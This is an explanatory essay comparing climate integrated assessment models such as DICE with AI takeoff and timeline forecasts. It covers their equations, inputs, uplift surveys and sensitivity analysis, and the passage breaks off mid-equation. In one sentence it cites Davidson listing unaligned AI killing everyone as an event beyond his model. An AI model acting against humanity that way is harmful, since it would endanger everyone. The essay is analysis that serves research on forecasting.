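# What Critiques of Climate Integrated Assessment Models Teach About AI Takeoff Forecasts

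## What climate models and AI takeoff models calculate

An integrated assessment model (IAM) links the economy, greenhouse gas emissions, the climate and the damage from warming in one set of equations. Economists have built such models since about 1990, and the United States and other governments have used them to put a money value on a tonne of carbon dioxide. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now build similar models, which link the money and computing power put into AI to its abilities, and then to the speed at which AI takes over the research that improves it. Some of these models give a timeline forecast, the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. Others give a takeoff forecast, how fast AI goes from one high capability level to a much higher one. The newest models give both.

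Climate economists have argued for decades about how much to trust IAMs. Whether their arguments apply to AI takeoff models depends on how similar the two kinds of model are, which is easiest to see from their equations.

### DICE, step by step

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is a benefit-cost IAM, a small model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The economist William Nordhaus has revised it several times since the early 1990s. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out DICE-2023 in fifteen numbered equations, most of them short.

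Production comes first. The world makes a single commodity from capital K and labour L, with a productivity term A that grows on its own:

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

Here Ω is the share of output that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the share that society spends on cutting emissions. Without any new policy, the carbon dioxide released per unit of output falls by about 1.5% a year at first, and policy removes a further fraction μ of emissions.

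Another block of equations calculates how much of the gas stays in the air and how much warming follows. Its main constant is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 3.0°C, the centre of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's range. Part of the warming arrives within a few years and part over centuries.

Warming T then feeds back into production through the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the working-paper version, print it with its coefficient:

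Ω = 0.003467 · T²

At 3°C this gives a loss of 3.1% of output, and at 4.5°C a loss of 7.0%. The 3.1% is the sum of 1.6% from a survey of published damage studies, 1% from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5% that the two economists added by judgement for whatever the studies leave out.

Cutting emissions also reduces output, and each additional tonne costs more to remove than the last. The cost share Λ equals 0.109 · μ^2.6 in 2020, where μ is the fraction of emissions removed, so removing half of all emissions that year would have cost about 1.8% of output and removing all of them about 11%.

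An imaginary planner then chooses how much the whole world saves and cuts emissions in each five-year step, to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being from consumption over time. A discount factor gives later consumption less weight. In DICE-2023 the planner's best path cuts emissions by 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100 and leaves the world 2.6°C warmer at the end of the century, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. The same calculation yields the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For 2020, under current policies, it is $66. It would be $32 with a constant discount rate of 5% a year and $485 with a rate of 1%.

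### The other kind of IAM

Many other IAMs are process-based: large models that simulate energy and land use in detail to find routes to a climate target. Their users want to know which mix of power plants, farms and fuels could hold warming to 2°C, and at what cost. The modellers' own association, IAMC, notes that with few exceptions, warming does not damage the economy in these models. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, makes nearly the same distinction between "detailed process" models and aggregated ones. NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* points out that the small models represent regions and industries poorly, while the large ones are less transparent and too big for a full analysis of uncertainty.

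The two kinds of model are connected. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that clean technology can replace all fossil fuel at $515 a tonne in 2050, a price they took from a statistical analysis of process-based model runs.

A critique of one kind of IAM may not apply to the other. The economist Robert Pindyck, for instance, wrote his critique about benefit-cost IAMs, and his objections to damage functions mostly don't apply to a process-based model that has none. Process-based models raise other doubts, such as whether anyone could build the assumed technologies at the assumed speed and cost. AI takeoff models are small and highly aggregated, like the benefit-cost model DICE, but most are closer to process-based models in that they put no value on the outcome.

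### Biological anchors (2020)

The AI models build on one another, and the oldest is now mainly of historical interest. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depended on how much computation such training would take with 2020 methods and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

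Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the requirement by analogy with the brain. Computation comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The estimates to which she gave most weight use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs while processing as much data as a person handles in a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16, ten times her central figure for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, about 3 × 10^14, and K · P^α is the number of training samples a network of that size needs. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. Cotra thought values from one second to several years were plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. H multiplies everything else, so making it ten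 times larger makes the answer ten times larger.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has summarised the results. The median estimates for networks with short, medium and long horizons are about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, and together these carry 65% of the weight. Three further "anchors" start from the computation done by a human brain up to the age of 32 (10^28 FLOP, 5% of the weight), the size of the human genome (10^33, 10%) and the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution (10^41, 10%). The last 10% covers the chance that all of these estimates are too low. The lowest and highest medians differ by a factor of ten trillion.

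To estimate how much computation would be affordable, Cotra extended three trends. In the forecast, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The forecast has no feedback loop, so algorithms improve on the same schedule whether or not AI can do research.

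### The Full Takeoff Model (2023)

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements and asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

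The central quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI needs 10^32 FLOP, at 2020 efficiency, to perform 20% of tasks and 10^36 to perform 100%. That is a gap of 10,000 times, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was possible. He drew on several kinds of evidence. The improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a gap of about 100,000 times, while a comparison of brain size with intelligence, which he described as extrapolating "heroically", suggested about 100.

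The other inputs are growth rates for human investment and the returns to research on software and on chips. Davidson reached his headline estimate in stages. Simple division, with people alone driving progress, gave a takeoff of 8 years. Modeling human investment more fully lengthened it to 12. Adding the loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, cut that to 5. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, the median fell to about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework, partly because of the loop and partly because Davidson allowed for more spending.

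### One turn of the loop

The later models keep this mechanism in some form, so it is worth following once around. Effective compute C in the largest training run is a product:

C = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A higher C raises f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People then move to the remaining tasks, so total research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f). If AI labour is plentiful, output rises further, up to a factor of 1/(1 − f)³ under Davidson's best guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit output. Research therefore speeds up by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when 20% of tasks are automated, and 2 to 8 when half are.

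More research improves software at a rate set by the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Davidson estimated r at 1.25, based partly on a figure for the growth of research spending that he called shaky. He expected cumulative effort to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognized AI's potential, so software would improve by about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years. If AI took over half the research tasks overnight and doubled annual research effort, software would at first double every 1.1 years. This boost would fade as past research accumulated and new ideas became harder to find, unless the better software had meanwhile raised C enough to automate more tasks. Takeoff speed therefore depends on how quickly further automation offsets the fading.

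The race becomes simple once AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, and twice as much effort is available to do it. So each doubling lasts b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. If the first doubling takes one year, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take 2.8 years when r is 2, 3.9 years when r is 1.25 and about 7.5 years when r is 0.79. In the first two cases, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it, while in the third, each doubling takes longer than the last.

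### GATE (2025)

Davidson's model largely takes the growth of investment as given. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) treats it as a choice, which makes it the closest of these models to DICE. The paper's subtitle fairly describes GATE as "An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation".

The model has three modules. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation, both in the share of tasks that AI can do and in the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The third is a standard growth model that turns automation into output, some of which is reinvested in AI. As in DICE, a benevolent planner directs the whole economy to maximise the net present value of consumption. Users set the inputs, including the returns to research, the computation that full automation requires, the limits to hardware efficiency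 and how easily AI can substitute for people. The model then calculates the paths of output, consumption, investment and automation over time.

So the feedback in GATE runs through the whole economy, where a richer world buys more compute, as well as through the research lab. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model omits data as an input, keeps the list of tasks fixed, and lets productivity grow only through AI. Another omission matters more for a comparison with climate models. Like DICE, GATE has a planner whose objective depends only on consumption, but DICE includes climate damages, while none of GATE's three modules has a term for harm that AI might do.

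### The AI Futures Model (2025, revised in 2026)

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, dropped the analogy with the brain. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a measured trend in time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The research organisation METR publishes these measurements for successive AI systems. The forecasters extend the trend to the horizon at which they guess that AI could take over all coding at a leading company. They adjust the trend downwards for a possible slowdown in computing power, and upwards both for the help AI gives to its own development and on the theory that successive doublings of the horizon get easier.

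Three milestones mark the way, and they recur in most discussion of the model.

- An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and make human researchers unnecessary to it. It needs "research taste" equal to that of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
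- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. For the calculation, the forecasters translate this into the ability to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

Beyond these lies superintelligence, which they place twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

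The loop has two parts in this model. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but this helps less as chips run short. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. After the SAR milestone, the main question is whether taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With median parameters it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79 in the formula above. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. The formula leaves out growth in the chip supply, so progress in the full model is faster than either figure suggests.

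The model produces a spread of dates and durations. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it gives a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland then adjusts for what the model omits, such as AI's effect on chip production, which brings his all-things-considered forecasts to 30% and 60%. A reader who quotes a number from the project needs to know whether it is a model output or an all-things-considered forecast. The forecasters also revise their dates. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

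### Where the parts match

Set side by side, the two families share a skeleton.

| Part of DICE | Nearest part of an AI model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output produces emissions | Investment and research produce effective compute | Emissions are an unwanted by-product. Companies buy compute on purpose. |
| Climate sensitivity: warming per doubling of carbon dioxide | r: doublings of software per doubling of research | Climate sensitivity describes a physical system. r describes what researchers achieve, and it sits inside a loop that can run away. |
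| Damage function: warming to lost output | Capability-to-automation link: effective compute or time horizon to tasks automated | The damage function gives a loss in money. The automation link gives a share of tasks or a milestone, with no value attached. |
| Cost of cutting emissions | None in most models | Slowing down, or spending more on safety, is rarely an option inside the model. |
| Discount rate and planner | Only in GATE | The other models forecast. They do not recommend. |
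| Results for 2100 and later | Milestones from a few years to a few decades away | New data can contradict an AI forecast within months. |

The damage function and the automation link are each the step where evidence is thinnest and the modeller's choice most affects the result. But climate damage leaves less income to invest, which lowers later output and emissions, so the loop slightly damps itself. Automation raises research effort, which brings more automation. An error in r therefore compounds with each cycle, as the five doublings showed, while an error in DICE's damage coefficient does not compound in the path of warming.

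Takeoff forecasts have no discount rate, which lets them avoid an ethical dispute. Much of the disagreement over the social cost of carbon is about how much a person alive in 2100 should count today, and a forecast of when AI will automate coding doesn't have to answer that question. But people can't decide what to do from a takeoff forecast alone. A government deciding whether to delay a training run has to supply its own judgment of what is at stake.

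The other major difference is how long it takes to check the forecasts. Barrage and Nordhaus write that computers have improved far more than modelling since 1992, and that finding out whether accuracy has improved "will await a few more decades of experience". Kokotajlo revised his forecast date after three months, when he had new AI models to measure.

### Four charges

Critics say IAMs rest on arbitrary parameters, suggest false precision, neglect extreme outcomes and influence policy more than they should. Climate modellers and AI takeoff modellers have both partly conceded each criticism.

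Barrage and Nordhaus write that many of DICE's long-run assumptions rest on "very thin evidence". The AI Futures Project grounds some of its parameters in data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model, compared with 8 in METR's own. It reports that one of the 33, which governs how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

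Uncertain inputs still produce precise-looking outputs, such as $66 a tonne or a median of mid-2028. Cotra's calculation gave a median of 2052, but she reported 2050 because a round number would look less exact.

Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damage function for warming of up to 4°C and warn against using it beyond that. The AI models include very fast takeoffs, but they don't calculate what would happen to people in one. In 1% of Davidson's simulations, takeoff takes less than four months. He lists "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the events his framework cannot predict.

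The charge about policy applies most clearly to climate models, since the American government used the social cost of carbon for years to assess regulations. AI forecasts have so far had a less formal influence. Epoch AI judged in a 2022 summary that Cotra's draft had already informed work on AI governance and had probably shaped the views of many safety researchers, though few of them were likely to have read all 200 pages.

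## Tracing each input to its source

Robert Pindyck argued in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that IAMs rely on arbitrary parameters. Anyone who builds an IAM has to choose many numbers and equations, he argued, and some of those choices have almost no evidence behind them but a huge effect on the results. He wrote in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that "the model can be used to obtain almost any result one desires". A modeler can choose parameter values that reflect an opinion about climate policy, and the result will look like a scientific finding.

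Pindyck grants that modellers generally try to base their equations on climate science and economics, but he argues that neither field establishes what several of the numbers should be. He concludes that governments should not use IAMs to set policy.

### The discount rate

Pindyck's main example is the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a gain or loss for each year that it lies in the future. At a rate r, a loss L that arrives after t years has a present value of

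L / (1 + r)^t

A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $370 billion today at a discount rate of 1%, $52 billion at 3% and $7.6 billion at 5%. A government that discounts at 1% would therefore pay almost 50 times as much to prevent the loss as one that discounts at 5%, even if they agreed on every fact about the climate. The social cost of carbon in DICE is only about 15 times as high at 1% as at 5%, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does part of its damage much sooner.

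The discount rate combines a forecast of how much richer people will become with an ethical judgement about how much a later person's well-being should count. Economists can narrow the choice of rate by studying growth and the returns that savers accept, but this evidence can't settle the ethical judgement. Pindyck thinks differences in inputs like this one largely explain why Nordhaus (2008) and the British economist Nicholas Stern (2007) reached such different conclusions about how far to cut emissions.

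That example also supports a reply to Pindyck. Readers can trace the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern to a few inputs because both economists wrote their inputs down. If each had offered only a considered opinion, it would have been much harder to see where they differed. Pindyck anticipates this reply and answers that the equations merely reflect the modeller's own expert opinion, so it would be better to ask experts directly, perhaps with the help of simple, transparent models. That answer concedes much of the case for explicit inputs, since anyone can see and dispute the parameters of a simple, transparent model.

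Data also limit the modeller's freedom with some inputs. Climate scientists would not accept a climate sensitivity of 0.5°C or 10°C. Pindyck expected the feedbacks that determine climate sensitivity to stay largely unknown for the foreseeable future, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. His charge fits the discount rate far better than the climate sensitivity, so a reader has to judge each of a model's inputs separately.

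### Measured, estimated or guessed

An input is measured if someone observed the quantity itself in the setting the model describes. It is estimated from related data if someone observed a different quantity and converted it, which adds an assumption. Any other input is a guess, even if it is well informed, and reusing it in another model doesn't make it more reliable. METR, for instance, describes the values in its eight-parameter model as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

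The table sorts several inputs to the AI Futures Model, along with the main inputs to the compute requirement in Cotra's biological anchors.

| Input | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model: time horizons of existing AI systems | Measured | METR's tests, in which the people who set the human times differed in skill from task to task |
| AI Futures Model: how fast research taste improves | Estimated | How quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures |
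| AI Futures Model: time horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Guessed | The forecasters' judgement |
| Biological anchors: operations per second (F) | Estimated | The human brain, with a tenfold increase added by judgement |
| Biological anchors: effective horizon (H) | Guessed | Anything from one second to several years |
| Biological anchors: weight on each anchor | Guessed | Cotra's judgement |

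The results of both models depend heavily on a guess. Cotra's growth rates imply that affordable effective compute doubles about 1.3 times a year while spending is rising, if algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years. A tenfold larger compute requirement therefore delays the forecast date by about 2.6 years, or by about four years once spending stops outgrowing the economy. The median requirements for short-horizon and long-horizon networks differ by five powers of ten because they use different values of H, and this moves the date by between 13 and 21 years.

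For the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The larger figure is 1,200 times the smaller, or about ten doublings. If the recent pace of one doubling every four months continues, that is a difference of almost three and a half years.

Sorting the inputs shows which are weak, but a modeller also needs to know which matter. The usual way to find out is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input to another plausible value, holding the rest fixed, and seeing how much the answer changes. When METR did this with its small model, changes to two inputs delayed automation most: how quickly software gets harder to improve, and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. Changing the relative importance of labour and computing power made little difference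 because both grow quickly in the model.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides a similar analysis, which it calls superficial, of Davidson's model. It also reruns the full simulation with a more aggressive assumption about one input, the compute needed to automate all tasks.

### A forecast with three inputs

Kokotajlo wrote in the same December post that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. He wanted a high-quality study every six months for several years, and no such series existed. By August 2026 the forecasters had decided to use uplift anyway. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave it more weight than either time horizons or AI companies' revenue, and they introduced it with a model small enough to work by hand:

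months until AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the uplift today, and A is the uplift at which AI would count as an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so U − 1 is the part of an engineer's speed that AI adds. D is the number of months this part takes to double, and the simple model holds it constant.

Kokotajlo's median values are 2x for U, 20x for A and five months for D. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂(19)). At five months each, the doublings take 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

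| Change from Kokotajlo's values | Doublings needed | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds only 0.7 of a doubling, which takes about three and a half months.

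Today's uplift is inside the same logarithm, so halving U − 1 adds five months to the wait, just as doubling A − 1 does. But the plausible values of U − 1 differ by a much larger factor than those of A − 1. Moving from 2x to 1.04x cuts the added speed from 1 to 0.04, a factor of 25, and the threshold would have to rise to 476x to cause the same delay. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so increasing it by 10% makes the whole wait 10% longer.

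The forecasters had measured the trend in time horizons well but had very little idea where it should end. After switching to uplift, they have a better idea of the endpoint but poor measurements of the current level.

The threshold is still a guess. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in its median case, and the forecasters lowered that because the model leaves out AI that can do a coding task but less efficiently than a person. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that a speedup for human engineers, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them. If that is right, trying other values for A won't fix the forecast.

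Changing one input at a time can also mislead when two inputs share a source. The 4x uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time both come from surveys of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Someone who trusts the surveys should change both, which shortens the wait to nine months.

### Where the uplift figures come from

The low figure of 1.04x comes from the second of two randomised trials by METR. In both, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. The second, reported in METR (2026), covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x, and 47 new ones took 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

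METR considers these figures a poor proxy for the real effect and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times unreliable. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately uses values that lean high to explore how much selection effects could matter, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

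The settings also differ. METR studied open-source developers using the AI tools of late 2025, while the relevant uplift for the forecast is the one at a leading AI company in August 2026. METR's measurement was careful, but its result is an estimate from related data when used in this forecast.

The high figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, gives a geometric mean of about 4x and notes that answers varied widely. Anthropic expects that the true increase in output was somewhat lower.

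People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher, because people use AI for quick extras that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest answers of any group. Selection could distort this survey too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

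The third figure Kokotajlo cites is a private estimate of 1.7x from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers all the labour in AI research, so the figure for coding alone should be higher. Outsiders can't check a private estimate, but Greenblatt has published similar ones. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering, with "low confidence, low precision". Kokotajlo also defers partly to Greenblatt and Lifland on the doubling time, so Greenblatt's judgement influences two of the three inputs.

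### Estimates from other data

Researchers have tried to get around both the trials and the surveys. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that colleagues disagree with him, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

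researcher uplift = 8^β

With β at one half, the result is 2.8x. It barely changed when Thomas Kwa tested other assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. It is much more sensitive to β, which he set at roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give 1.9x, and 0.7 would give 4.3x.

The eightfold increase may also overstate useful output. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody needs. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, his more detailed model gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x, compared with his central estimate of about 2.5x.

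Kwa's 2.5x speedup covers a researcher's whole job, while the same basic calculation gives 8x for coding alone. In the three-parameter model, an Automated Coder arrives in 18 months with the 2.5x figure and in seven months with the 8x figure. Comparing uplift figures therefore requires checking which kind of work each one covers.

Two other projects used language models to judge how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and found time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with AI. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, these contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. Both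 organisations treat their results as upper limits, since people without AI would have chosen different work.

### How fast uplift is growing

Of the three inputs, the doubling time has the least evidence behind it, although it scales the entire forecast. It rests largely on two Anthropic surveys, one reporting a 1.25x speedup from a model released in September 2025 and the other a 4x speedup from Mythos Preview. The added speed grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities, Lifland and colleagues recalculated as if it had arrived on trend, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months.

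The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median among some of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different group. The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff would not affect the doubling time unless it had grown. That holds if staff overstate the added speed by the same proportion each time. But if every answer is too high by 0.2, the added speed grew from 0.05 to 2.8, or 56-fold, and the doubling time before the trend correction falls from two months to 1.2. A constant bias can therefore make growth look slower than it was, while also making today's uplift look too high.

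### Choosing values and settling disputes

Pindyck's worry that modellers pick inputs to suit their conclusions also applies here. In a footnote, Lifland and colleagues say they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. They are also somewhat encouraged that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the values for each method.

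Still, explicit inputs let readers identify what the forecasters disagree about. Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder was about four years away when he wrote his post. If he came to believe that Anthropic's staff really were getting an uplift equivalent to working four times faster, he would cut that to about 1.3 years. He expects some people at Anthropic would lengthen their forecasts if the uplift proved much lower than they think.

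Estimates also differ on how much uplift it takes to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt estimates about 5x, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic says it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be about 40x. The answer depends heavily on how much labour and computing power each limit research. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, so a 4x uplift speeds up overall progress by about 1.75x. He also finds weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these the same uplift gives 1.3x and 2.1x.

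These are questions of fact, unlike the ethical part of the discount rate. Greenblatt has asked Anthropic to publish the exact wording of its survey and would like an outside organisation to run such surveys across AI companies. Anthropic says in the system card for its later model Claude Opus 5 that it keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but publishes only a limited amount of them for competitive reasons.

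## Testing the shape of the equations

An equation of the wrong shape gives wrong answers even when its inputs are accurate. METR and Epoch AI changed one input at a time, which addresses doubt about the values in the equations (parameter uncertainty). Because the equations stay the same throughout, this method can't address doubt about whether they are right or complete (structural uncertainty).

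A modeller can test an equation by replacing it with another, fitting the replacement to the same data and comparing the forecasts. Two curves can nearly match across the range of the data and still diverge widely beyond it. Suppose some quantity is the sum of x² and 0.1·x⁷. Up to x = 1, the second term adds at most a tenth to the first, which noisy measurements could easily hide. The second term is about three times the first at x = 2 and about 24 times at x = 3.

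The comparison is easiest to interpret when the new equation contains the old one as a special case. Switching off the new part should then reproduce the old forecast, so any difference when it is switched on must come from that part.

### Damage at 3°C and at 6°C

*Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes the 2016 version of DICE, which puts climate damage at 2.1% of global income for 3°C of warming and 8.5% for 6°C. The second figure is about four times the first because damage in the model rises with the square of warming. The printed equation also divides the damage term by one plus itself, which would lower the 8.5% to 7.8%, but the reported figures omit this step. DICE-2023 also squares warming, but its coefficient is about 50% larger.

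The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had already tried a different shape. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, started from the 2008 version of DICE, whose damage curve is almost the same as the 2016 one, and added a term:

share of consumption left = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Without the last term, this is the DICE curve. Weitzman set the two new constants so that 6°C of warming would cost half of all consumption and 12°C would cost 99%. The table also includes a curve of the kind Pindyck uses as an example, set here to match DICE at 3°C, in which damage rises roughly with the cube of warming.

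| Warming | Loss in DICE-2016 | Loss with a cubic curve | Loss with Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 4.8% | 9% |
| 5°C | 5.9% | 9% | 25% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 15% | 50% |

Up to 3°C the three curves are within about a percentage point of each other, and no study of damages is accurate enough to show which is right. But at 6°C the largest loss is about six times the smallest. "All damage functions are made up", Weitzman writes, "especially for extreme situations", and he invites readers to substitute their own guesses for his.

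Nordhaus has some evidence for the shape of his damage function. When he and Andrew Moffat collected the published damage estimates for DICE-2016, they found no sign of a sharp upward bend. But estimates for high temperatures are speculative, so this is weak evidence about what happens at 6°C. In *Few and not so far between*, the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner also found that duplicate estimates and omitted variables had made the relationship between warming and damage look flatter than it is. Replacing the damage function in DICE-2013R with their preferred estimate raised the social cost of carbon for 2015 three- to fourfold.

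Pindyck points out that drawing parameters at random doesn't solve this problem, because changing the coefficient of a quadratic function can't make it cubic. In *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer (2024) therefore drew at random from several damage-function shapes as well as from the parameter values within each. This is an improvement, but it covers only the shapes that someone thought to include.

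### What an early emissions cut buys

A steeper damage curve makes the planner in DICE cut emissions faster, but it has less effect on the pattern over time. Grubb, Wieners and Yang (2021), in *Modeling myths*, ran DICE-2016 with its own damage function, with damages five times as large and with Weitzman's curve. In all three runs, spending on emissions cuts started low and rose steadily until emissions reached zero. They trace this pattern to the equation for the cost of cutting emissions, which has the form

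cost in year t = c(t) · μ^θ

where μ is the fraction of emissions removed, θ is a constant and c(t) falls over time on a fixed schedule. The cost depends on how much the world cuts in that year and on nothing that happened before. A world that had spent 40 years building coal plants would pay the same for a 50% cut as one that had spent them building wind farms. Clean technology also gets cheaper at the same rate whether or not anyone buys it, so it pays to wait. On DICE-2016's best path, emissions rise until 2050 and don't reach zero until 2130.

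Grubb and colleagues argue that the evidence contradicts this equation. Past energy transitions have typically taken 20 to 40 years because power stations, buildings and roads last so long. The cost of solar power fell by a factor of five in about a decade as countries installed more of it. Reviews of the evidence found that the cost fell by close to 20% each time capacity doubled.

They replaced the cost equation with one that contains DICE's as a special case:

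cost in year t = c(t) · [(1 − p) · μ^θ + p · k · (speed at which μ is rising)^θ]

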